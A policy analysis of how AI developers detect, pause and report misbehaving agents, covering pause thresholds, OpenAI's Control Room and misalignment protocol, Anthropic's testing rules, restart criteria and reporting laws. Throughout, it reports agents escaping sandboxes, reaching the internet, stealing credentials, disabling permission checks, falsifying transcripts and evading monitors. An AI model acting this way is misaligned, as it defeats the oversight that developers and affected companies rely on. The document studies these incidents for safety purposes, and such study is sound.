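H, the harm per hour, is the least certain quantity. The threshold is 1 per cent if real misbehaviour would do $5 million of harm an hour, but 9 per cent at $500,000 and 0.1 per cent at $50 million. At 23:10, nobody knows which figure fits a borrowed key. The developer also has a reason to guess low, because it pays for every needless pause while much of the harm falls on companies such as Hugging Face. If the developer set values in advance for broad kinds of event, such as unauthorised internet access or stolen credentials, the guess would at least not be left to someone tired or behind schedule that night.

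Harm also builds up unevenly. A malicious package does much of its damage soon after publication, whereas an agent reading a folder may do none until it finds something sensitive. Some losses from stopping don't depend on how long the pause lasts. A training run may lose all its progress since its last saved version, even if staff restart it five minutes later.

A pause can also hurt people who depend on the agent. Suppose a company's agent has shut down the old payment system and is about to start the new one when a monitor stops it. The company can't take payments until somebody intervenes, so C may be many times higher than the price of idle computers. Developers need a safer way to stop the agent in such cases. The software could let the agent complete or reverse the current step under close restrictions, or hand the step to a person who can. Suspending a session instead of destroying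 it keeps the work and preserves the agent's state for investigators.

The third difficulty is political. At a threshold of about 1 per cent, a developer that follows the formula should accept as many as a hundred needless pauses for each justified one. Those needless pauses would cost $5 million in total, the same as an hour of real misbehaviour, so under the formula the developer would break even. The research team, however, would see a hundred mistaken interruptions and one real incident in which little happened because the agent was paused.

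Managers who want fewer interruptions can keep the pause rule but raise the threshold at which the monitor rates an alert as severe, or let responders dismiss alerts on weaker evidence. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed correct flags on training environments even without the added pressure of a pause rule. Retuning does sometimes improve a monitor. OpenAI has been tuning the safeguards on its long-running agents to interrupt people less, and says it is doing so "without weakening the safeguards". Checking that claim requires testing recall as well as counting interruptions, and planted cases would help test recall.

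A budget for needless pauses might also help. A developer that expects a hundred in a year can set aside $5 million at the start and treat each one as planned spending. A research team that gets its lost computing time back has less reason to argue with the responder. Managers should worry if the pauses run well over the budget, and ask questions if hardly any occur.

### Stop-work authority on oil rigs

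People who have permission to stop work may not use it. The offshore oil industry has for years tried a policy called stop-work authority, which allows any worker, however junior, to halt a job that looks dangerous.

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had this authority on 20 April 2010. That evening, a pressure test gave readings that should have warned them the well wasn't sealed. The people in charge accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings and carried on. The well blew out a few hours later, killing 11 people. In the weeks before, Lloyd's Register had surveyed the crew for the rig's owner, Transocean, and many workers had said they feared reprisals for reporting mistakes or other problems.

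US offshore rules now require operators to let anyone on a facility stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Operators must also name one person with ultimate authority over the work, who decides when it can resume. AI developers could sensibly do the same by letting many people pause an agent but very few restart it, because a mistaken restart may do much more harm than a mistaken pause, which loses some hours of work.

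The evidence on whether workers use their authority to stop work is limited. Deepwater Horizon is a single disaster, and the survey measured fear of reporting problems, not how often people stopped work. Companies can count how often workers stop work, but not how often they consider it and decide against it. Still, the rig's crew had written permission to stop, they had a warning, and their own lives were at risk, yet the work continued. An AI responder is in no physical danger from the agent, so she has less personal reason to insist on stopping it. But stopping a computer program is rarely dangerous in itself, whereas halting a well at the wrong moment can be.

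The rig also shows why it matters where the burden of proof lies. People discussed the pressure test and found an explanation that let them continue. A rule that only permits stopping does nothing once everyone present has been persuaded that there is no need. They would have been more likely to stop if a rule had required it unless somebody could prove the explanation, although a confident enough colleague can make a bad explanation sound conclusive.

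### How much to stop

A responder who decides to pause must also decide what to pause, from a single command to every model a company has trained from the same starting point.

| What stops | Example | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| An action | Claude Code's auto mode refuses a command | The agent, by another route |
| A session | OpenAI's monitor pauses a long-running agent | Other sessions with the same model and task |
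| A workload | Responders end the ExploitGym runs on 19 July | The same model in other tests and in staff use |
| A model | OpenAI pauses all internal access to its long-running model | Models trained from it or alongside it |
| A model family | OpenAI halts its research model and the models derived from it | Unrelated models in the same faulty environment |

Wider pauses cost more, so the threshold for them should usually be higher. If stopping one workload costs $50,000 an hour and stopping all frontier training costs $5 million, suspected misbehaviour that would cause $5 million of harm an hour justifies stopping the workload at a probability of 1 per cent, but stopping all frontier training only at 50 per cent. This favours pausing the session first and widening the pause as the evidence grows.

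The exception arises because copies of a model share their weights. A confirmed case of an agent stealing a password therefore changes what the developer should expect from every other session running that model, even on different tasks, whereas a human employee's theft is little evidence about their colleagues.

One confirmed incident can sharply raise the estimated risk of other runs, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its new model is badly behaved and would break out of bounds in one run in ten on a certain kind of task. A well-behaved model would do so in one run in ten thousand. A new run then has about a 0.5 per cent chance of going wrong, which is below the 1 per cent threshold for a pause. The developer examines its first run and confirms that the model broke out of bounds. Because a badly behaved model is a thousand times as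 likely to do this, the chance that the model is badly behaved rises from 5 to 98 per cent. The next run now has nearly a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, so the developer should pause all such runs without waiting for a monitor to flag each one.

Clean runs also count as evidence, but only if they were monitored. If reviewers had already examined a hundred runs of the same task and found nothing, one bad run would no longer justify such a strong conclusion, because a badly behaved model would have been very unlikely to get through them all undetected. The developer should then look harder at what was different about the run that failed.

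If the task's design caused the misbehaviour, stopping the task may be enough. Anthropic's internal research model, for example, gave up much more readily once told it could end a broken task without penalty. But responders seldom know the cause on the first day, so it is sensible to start by pausing every run of that model on similar tasks, and to widen the pause if the confirmed act suggests the model would do the same elsewhere. Models derived from it are also suspect because they may inherit the behaviour, though further training can remove it.

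Agents can also share an environment, as the last row of the table suggests. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. *Pacing model development* reports that in the same period OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. Starting with a broad pause instead of a small one was right in the circumstances, because responders knew that the containment was unsound but did not know which agents had got past it.

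### The run that did not stop

The 30-minute rule was about a month old when an agent's behaviour tested it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training, which was not supposed to have access to the live internet, was trying to answer a question about the author of a blog post. When its searches failed, it found a way to reach an outside chatbot, checked that the route worked and sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and the other four asked for ways to search or reach the wider web, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

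An OpenAI responder reviewed the alert within 18 minutes of the escape, well within the company's notification goal. But the run did not stop automatically as staff expected, and they were confused about whether it should have been stopped at all. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) attributes the delay to a failure of the automatic shutdown system.

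That explains only part of it, since a person could have stopped the run and eventually did. Reaching the internet from a sealed environment seems to be the kind of boundary violation the rule describes. If OpenAI classed the alert as severe, responders took about five times as long as the rule allows, and nobody could have shown that the alert was a false positive.

Automation may have made it harder for responders to decide whether to pause an agent. When software is supposed to end dangerous runs, a run that is still going could mean that the software has failed or that it has classified the run as safe. A responder who doesn't know which of these happened may reasonably hesitate to overrule the software. Developers can prevent this by keeping the duty to pause with the responder whatever the software does, and by having the software report whether it tried to stop the run.

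The automatic stop that OpenAI was planning in August might not have helped either. OpenAI described it as a safeguard for when paged staff do not respond, but in September a reviewer responded almost at once. If acknowledging an alert is enough to cancel the stop, a run can continue while the reviewer is still unsure whether it should. It would be safer for the countdown to continue until a named person records a decision to let the run go on and the reason for it.

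OpenAI's leaders then went much further than the responders had and paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools of the company's most capable models until they had confirmed the repair and attacked the system themselves in further tests. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved. It called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, which is fair for an incident that consisted of a few questions to a chatbot. But the scope of the pause reflected the failed safeguard rather than the harm done. The company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, so every other run that relied on the same controls had lost part of its justification.

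Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. OpenAI responded better than it had in July, when responders took about twice as long to begin stopping the runs and the company restarted its hacking tests without understanding what the agents had been doing.

This time the pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which appears to count from the day of the escape. During the pause, OpenAI ran teams of agents against its own research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through weaknesses that the company says it then repaired. OpenAI did not find a route to the internet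 that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The pause was worthwhile even if the original incident was minor, because the same weaknesses would otherwise have been open to agents in the next training run.

OpenAI set the conditions for ending the pause and judged for itself that it had met them. It disclosed the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported that their pilot review earlier in the year found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

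The company also says it improved its shutdown systems before restarting. It could check the human part of that improvement with unannounced drills. In each drill, a harmless test run would set off a severe alert at night, the automatic stop would be set to fail, and someone would time how long the responders take to end the run by hand.

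## The incident-response plans developers have described

When an OpenAI model reached the internet on 20 September 2026, responders were confused about whether the run should have stopped. A response plan should settle such questions before an alarm by defining which events trigger a response, how to rate their severity, who is responsible for the response, what to shut off and which evidence to keep. It also states who may make disruptive decisions such as pausing a model, what must be true before work resumes, and how the company will review its own conduct.

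Most of these elements come from ordinary computer security. The American baseline is NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3, 2025). The previous edition described a cycle from preparation through detection and containment to a review afterwards. The current one spreads the work across an organisation's whole security programme and advises staff to share lessons as they learn them instead of waiting until the end. It calls for organisations to declare incidents using predefined criteria and to protect the integrity of their evidence. Responders also need criteria for starting recovery, and they check that backups are sound before using them, confirm that the restored systems work normally, and formally declare the recovery over.

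### What an AI agent adds

The baseline depends on responders being able to find whatever an attacker compromised and replace it with a clean copy. Both steps are harder with a model, because the same weights may be running in thousands of sessions and the developer may hold dozens of saved checkpoints and several models derived from them. A plan for agents therefore needs an up-to-date register of copies, which might have helped OpenAI find the last live checkpoint of its research model sooner in July.

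The register should also cover models that learned from the suspect one, because a misbehaving model may pass on its behaviour even to a model that shares none of its weights. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI extends its alignment tests to models that it never releases but uses as teachers for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

A model's equivalent of a clean backup is a checkpoint saved before the model learned to misbehave. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. They discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

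This was fairly easy because staff noticed early. Responders can't choose a clean checkpoint if nobody was measuring the behaviour when it began, so OpenAI would have found it much harder to do the same with its research model. The company learned only after the breach that unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during training.

Preserving evidence can also conflict with containment. OpenAI sensibly locked its research model away, but METR then couldn't question or rerun it. Anthropic's most informative findings about its own incidents came from rerunning the models involved. A plan could allow for both by setting aside a sealed environment where a few investigators may run a withdrawn model.

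### OpenAI's misalignment protocol

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Warnings may come from automated monitors, employees, users, regulators or the press. The plan gives procedures for deciding whether an event is an AI safety incident, rating its severity and notifying the right teams. Those teams then contain the incident and look for its root cause. Afterwards OpenAI may hold a retrospective "if needed". A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents.

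The Hugging Face breach exposed the gap between the two plans. OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit neatly into its traditional categories of safety and security incidents, and in August it announced that it was adding a misalignment protocol to the AI safety plan.

Under the protocol, OpenAI will define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level of severity requires. Its examples are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls. Misbehaviour that an employee notices will go through the same triage as a monitor's flag. OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part in a response and clarify who can make which decisions.

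In August, most of this was still a plan. OpenAI's monitors could already page staff at any hour, and staff already had the 30-minute rule for deciding when to pause. But the company was still developing the severity framework, the list of teams, the decision rights and the tools for halting evaluations company-wide.

OpenAI was also setting thresholds for misbehaviour during training. These would separate cases that need immediate containment, cases it can correct during the run, and cases it can correct before the next run. Waiting until the next run is the riskiest option, because the model may keep learning the behaviour until the current run ends, and any checkpoint saved in the meantime may contain it.

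In September, OpenAI adopted a framework for reporting misalignment under which any employee can flag a case for investigation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further. With this framework, the team that saw agents using a message board in May would have had an obvious place to report it, but a reporting channel doesn't oblige anyone to stop a run.

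The largest addition is Control Room, a central system that OpenAI announced in November for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job receives an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room marks the job's number as terminated and refuses all further requests from that job. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores Control Room's earlier answers to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, no research job gets any model output.

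OpenAI put the control in the software that runs its models because researchers' own code is decentralised and changes often. This also helps with hostile agents, because an agent that takes over its test environment, as OpenAI's agents partly did in July, still needs the model to produce its next action. But Control Room stops only the model's output. A program the agent has already started on another machine could presumably keep running, and any credentials it stole would still work, so responders would have to deal with those separately.

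The 35 seconds also start only after a person or an automated system decides to stop the job, and in September that decision took about two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That should remove the hesitation for one clear kind of violation, but responders will still have to judge the others.

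### Anthropic's rules for testing and training

Anthropic's August post on its security and alignment work sets out measures for particular activities instead of a general response plan. The company found that its evaluations had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added the classifier that blocks escape attempts and moved its high-risk hacking tests into stronger sandboxes. It also searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out in tests that used its own sandbox tools. Models had used several misconfigurations but had not compromised any outside system.

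Anthropic's most detailed rules apply to outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular, which built the exercises behind Anthropic's incidents, was also involved in incidents at OpenAI and Meta, so a weakness at one tester can affect several developers.

Anthropic says testers should keep hacking exercises off the internet by default, allowing a connection only to the model, and check this restriction before every evaluation. It says they should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants people to supervise this escape test closely and recommends running it inside a second sandbox. If an exercise needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the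 tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

Two of the rules concern the task. Testers should confirm that it is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to finish, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in January. They should also state what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions. If someone has misconfigured the network, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the model a reason to think that what it sees is simulated.

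During each run, a monitor that knows the scope should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

ITPro describes these practices as requirements, but Anthropic writes that it has "asked" testers to commit to them and doesn't explain how it will check compliance. The rules also don't cover what happens after the exercise ends, including whom the tester must call, who keeps the transcripts, and which company may restart the exercise. These questions matter when an incident involves two companies, as it did with Anthropic and Irregular in July.

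### The two sets of measures compared

The table compares OpenAI's plan, including its later additions, with Anthropic's August post. "Silent" means only that the element doesn't appear in these accounts. Either company may have internal rules that it hasn't published.

| Element | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Planned in August for misalignment; by November, an automatic stop if a model in training reaches the internet | In force: probing or escaping a test environment, unexpected internet access, and leaving an exercise's scope |
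| Severity levels | In force for AI safety incidents in general; planned in August for misalignment | Silent |
| Owner | Response teams in force; list of teams required for misalignment planned in August | Silent, beyond alerting a person |
| Containment | Pause by paged staff in force in August; Control Room in force by November | In force: the classifier blocks the action and ends the task |
| Evidence | Silent in the misalignment protocol | Silent |
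| Decision rights | Planned in August | Silent |
| Restart | Rules on who approves it planned in August; safety review before each new stage in force by November | In force for training environments: repair, then renewed certification |
| Review | Retrospective "if needed" | Internal investigation under way; outside review by METR planned |

Anthropic's measures were further along in August, but they are narrower and mostly concern what software should do in the first seconds. OpenAI's plan covers far more of the decisions people must make afterwards, though the company had published little of it. Neither account includes an instruction for staff to preserve evidence, although OpenAI's responders did preserve some on 5 July, when they kept the compromised server's storage.

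### The burden of proof for a restart

A developer may reasonably assume that a well-tested run is safe until an incident gives it evidence that at least one of its assumptions was wrong. After that, whoever wants to restart the run should have to show what has changed. OpenAI had repaired only the server when it restarted on 7 July, which didn't meet that standard.

OpenAI has been stricter since then. In its August post on pacing development, it said staff were moving safety and alignment research into the more secure environments first. That order makes sense, because a pause also stops the research that might explain the incident. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until smaller ones had provided more evidence of alignment. This condition is unusual in requiring evidence about the model as well as its sandbox.

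Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI blocked the route its model had used in September at two independent layers, either of which would have been enough. During the pause, researchers gave code and hints to the agents that attacked OpenAI's research systems. This tested the systems harder than repeating the September escape would have, because the agents could look for other routes, and they found some. But each weakness they found is also some evidence that others remain, and OpenAI accepts that future models may find more. It would help to know how long the agents kept searching after the final repair without finding anything.

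Anthropic sets different conditions for resuming different activities. When it froze its training environments in April, it rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before re-entering training. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its previous job. A team that knows the criteria at the start has a harder time arguing later that it has done enough.

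After the July incidents, Anthropic resumed its hacking evaluations while it was still investigating why the models had misbehaved. Most training also resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed paused. Restarting without knowing the cause is defensible if the new safeguards would work even when the model behaves as badly as before. It is much harder to defend if they depend on the model following instructions, as the rule about stating the scope does. The case for restarting therefore rests on the sealed sandbox and the blocking classifier, with clearer prompts as a useful addition.

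### What a replay can show

Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying earlier situations. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, but not all of it.

The replay was a useful test of the monitoring, but it doesn't show that the cause was gone. The safeguards could catch only what the model still attempted, so the replay shows that the model kept misbehaving in at least some of these situations. A developer that reports it as a test of the model would be claiming more than the evidence supports.

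Even as a test of monitoring, a replay is limited because the model may not repeat the original action, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. The model's behaviour is partly random, and staff can't reconstruct the original environment perfectly. If a replay shows no problem, the repair may have worked or the model may not have attempted the action.

Developers can distinguish between these explanations by also replaying the situation without the repair. If the unrepaired model misbehaves in 30 per cent of replays, it has only about a 3 per cent chance of completing ten replays without misbehaving, so ten clean replays after the repair are good evidence that something has changed. If it misbehaves in only 5 per cent of replays, that chance is about 60 per cent, and staff would need 59 clean replays to bring it below 5 per cent.

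In one case that OpenAI rated as minor, the model launched another coding agent with its permission checks switched off in order to use a simple command-line tool, although the task didn't require this. At Anthropic, an agent that did much the same thing on a sensitive cluster caused a large number of jobs to be deleted. An action can look minor in a replay because the reconstructed environment contains nothing valuable for it to damage.

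The most serious objection is that the next failure may look different from the last one. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi warns that a developer that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's partial answer is that it found that improving a model's performance on tests derived from real incidents also led to safer behaviour in actual use, and that it hadn't seen any serious circumvention in the several weeks after it began restoring access. But access was limited, and the evidence came from the same monitoring that OpenAI was trying to validate.

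A fairer test would use some of the known incidents to design the safeguards and the rest to evaluate them. If a monitor caught all ten incidents in such an evaluation, it could still be missing about a quarter of similar cases, because ten is a small sample. The test would also not show whether the safeguards work against kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet seen.

To show that the cause is gone, a developer has to identify it, remove it and find that the behaviour disappears in situations the developer didn't use for training. Anthropic's retraining experiment on Claude Mythos 5 came close, but the improvement was only partial. If developers had to meet this standard before every restart, some would never restart. Passing a replay is enough to restore limited access under close monitoring, as OpenAI did, but it shouldn't be enough to remove the monitoring.

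### Safety cases before further training

In September 2026, eight days after its model reached the internet, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a broader condition that developers produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to safety-critical industries.

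OpenAI's proposal applies the idea of a safety case to training, long before deployment. Because a developer would need a valid safety case to continue a run, it would not have to prove that the run is dangerous before pausing it. The run is no longer justified once one of the safety case's assumptions fails, as happened in September.

By November OpenAI had put part of this into practice. Raj reports that every research job in which an agent uses a model must be linked to an approved safety case. If the cases list their assumptions clearly, responders could use the links to find every job that relies on a broken safeguard. Otherwise they would have to work out during the incident what to pause, as they did in July.

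OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi is unsure that full implementation would be enough but thinks it would be far better than current practice. If researchers need approval for every job, approvers may start granting it as automatically as users accept permission prompts.

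Outsiders may be able to test some of the arguments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors, including METR, which will examine alignment and monitoring with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Another assessor, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing claims that a safety case for a frontier run would need, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

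### Drills

NIST's baseline calls for organisations to learn from exercises as well as real incidents. Neither OpenAI's misalignment protocol nor Anthropic's August post mentions a drill in which staff practise responding to a misbehaving agent. Both companies do test their containment by having models attack it. These tests can reveal weaknesses in a sandbox, but they don't show whether on-call staff know they are allowed to stop a run.

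The escape in September was an unplanned test of OpenAI's incident response. OpenAI was lucky that the model was only asking a chatbot questions. If an agent had been publishing stolen credentials, the same confusion could have led to far more harm.

A developer could rehearse the parts of incident response that went worst in 2026. It could name a model without warning and time how long staff take to find and shut down every copy. With an outside tester, it could simulate a weekend break-in and see whether the two companies agree on who calls the victim. It could also rehearse the decision to restart by giving senior leaders a persuasive but incomplete case, in which the server has been fixed but nobody has explained the agents' behaviour. Leaders who approved the restart would be repeating the mistake of 7 July, but in a drill, where it would do no harm.

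### Deciding in advance or at the time

Developers disagree more about how firmly a plan should bind them than about what it should contain. The argument for binding commitments is that people make worse decisions about pausing once a release is close. OpenAI's executives reportedly answered warnings about unmonitored tests by pointing to the release schedule. If a company decides beforehand what will make it pause, staff don't have to win an argument about pausing under deadline pressure.

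One such commitment did take effect in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached this level in hacking, and it slowed the model's development as the framework required.

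A sceptic could object that OpenAI wrote the rule, interprets it and can change it. Under the framework, the company's leadership can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework as its models approach or cross the thresholds. The company says that it is applying tougher safeguards than before, and a framework that dates largely from 2023 probably needs revision. But a limit doesn't bind a company tightly if the company can revise it on reaching it. The framework would be more convincing if any relaxation applied only to future models, so that OpenAI couldn't loosen a rule to release the model that had just broken it.

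The case for discretion is that rules written in advance tend to address the wrong danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies share. Those conditions concern capabilities that emerge before the developer has suitable safeguards. In 2026, agents caused trouble by misbehaving, which a capability threshold may not cover. OpenAI concluded in August that it needed an approach that goes beyond its current framework.

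OpenAI also used its discretion cautiously in September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Its head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to proceed without permission. According to thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as a normal part of business. OpenAI might have released the model if its policy had been to act only when a numerical threshold was crossed.

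But the same freedom let the on-call staff leave the run going on 27 June and let someone approve the restart on 7 July. Outsiders also can't rely on it. On 12 September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. thezvi welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed two months later and hopes they will lead to what Altman pledged, but argues that they fall short of it. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a different commitment, under an accord with the White House.

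Competition gives developers another reason to avoid binding themselves, since a company that stops alone may only lose ground to rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by asking for rules that would apply to everyone. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national safety requirements, and Anthropic wants a verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. Competition is a fair argument against committing alone to long pauses in training, but it doesn't justify leaving the rest of a response plan vague, because a company loses almost nothing to its rivals by deciding in advance who may stop a run, which records to keep and who has to approve a restart.

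Developers could therefore commit in advance to a procedure and to who bears the burden of proof, while keeping their discretion over remedies. In May, OpenAI could have specified that a hacking test must stop if its agents attack the company's own network, and stay stopped until someone outside the research team accepts a written explanation of why the agents did so, even though nobody could have specified then how to repair a package server that agents had turned into a message board.

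## Telling affected parties and authorities

Under reporting laws, deadlines run from the day a developer discovers an incident, not the day the agent acted. Companies tend to treat the day they declare an incident as the day they discovered it. If responders take weeks to declare one, the authorities may hear about it weeks late. If responders decide that the event isn't an incident, the company may never tell outsiders about it.

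OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026. OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. After Reuters reported the episode in September, the company said the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

A regulator doesn't have to accept the company's own date of discovery. One OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the agents' message board in early July. If a law had required a report, the deadline could have differed by more than a month depending on whose knowledge counted.

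### What developers must report, and when

California's rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, who must report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
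- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

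New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that an amendment signed in March aligned some other key definitions with California's.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These are events that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the specific deadlines. Developers may sign the code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act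 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Under the code, the developer learns that its model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 for other harms |
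| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force, and enforceable by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |

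New York's wording gives a developer the least room to delay. The 72 hours begin once staff know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if nobody has declared one. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the EU code also covers suspicion, since signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure even if they only reasonably suspect that their model caused it.

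These reports go to governments, not to the organisation the agent attacked. Other laws, such as those on personal data, may require a developer to warn the victim, but a developer could meet every deadline in the table without doing so.

### A blocked escape, a break-in and a deceptive test result

Suppose a network control stops an agent that is trying to leave its sandbox. The attempt harms nobody, so it isn't a serious incident in the EU, and only the deception category in California's SB 53 could apply. The agent would have to use deception to subvert monitoring, for example by disguising its traffic to get past a monitor. Openly trying one address after another wouldn't count. SB 53 doesn't state that the attempt has to succeed, but the developer would still have to judge whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

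If a developer's internal research model breaks into another company, the developer may have no duty to report it in California. The state's SB 53 applies whether or not the developer has released the model, but an incident must meet a severity threshold to be reportable. Mission Local reports that at a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". The office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

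This is probably right for the categories that require injury or enormous damage, but it is less certain for deception. The official spoke 16 days before METR reported that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, so the question was worth asking again after that report. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, not trying to elicit deception. But the agents were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as "controls or monitoring", and someone would also have to show that this raised catastrophic risk.

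The third case is deception found only in a test. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model sometimes succeeded. California exempts such results from reporting, which is sensible because a duty to report them might discourage developers from running these tests. But the exemption doesn't apply if a model deceives its developer during an ordinary coding test, and the developer again has to assess the catastrophic risk. In the EU, neither result would be a serious incident unless harm followed. Signatories of the code would instead need to consider such results in the risk report they submit before releasing a model.

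The results for all three cases should be similar under New York's law if its definition of a critical safety incident matches California's. A developer could therefore have many worrying incidents without being required to report any of them in either state.

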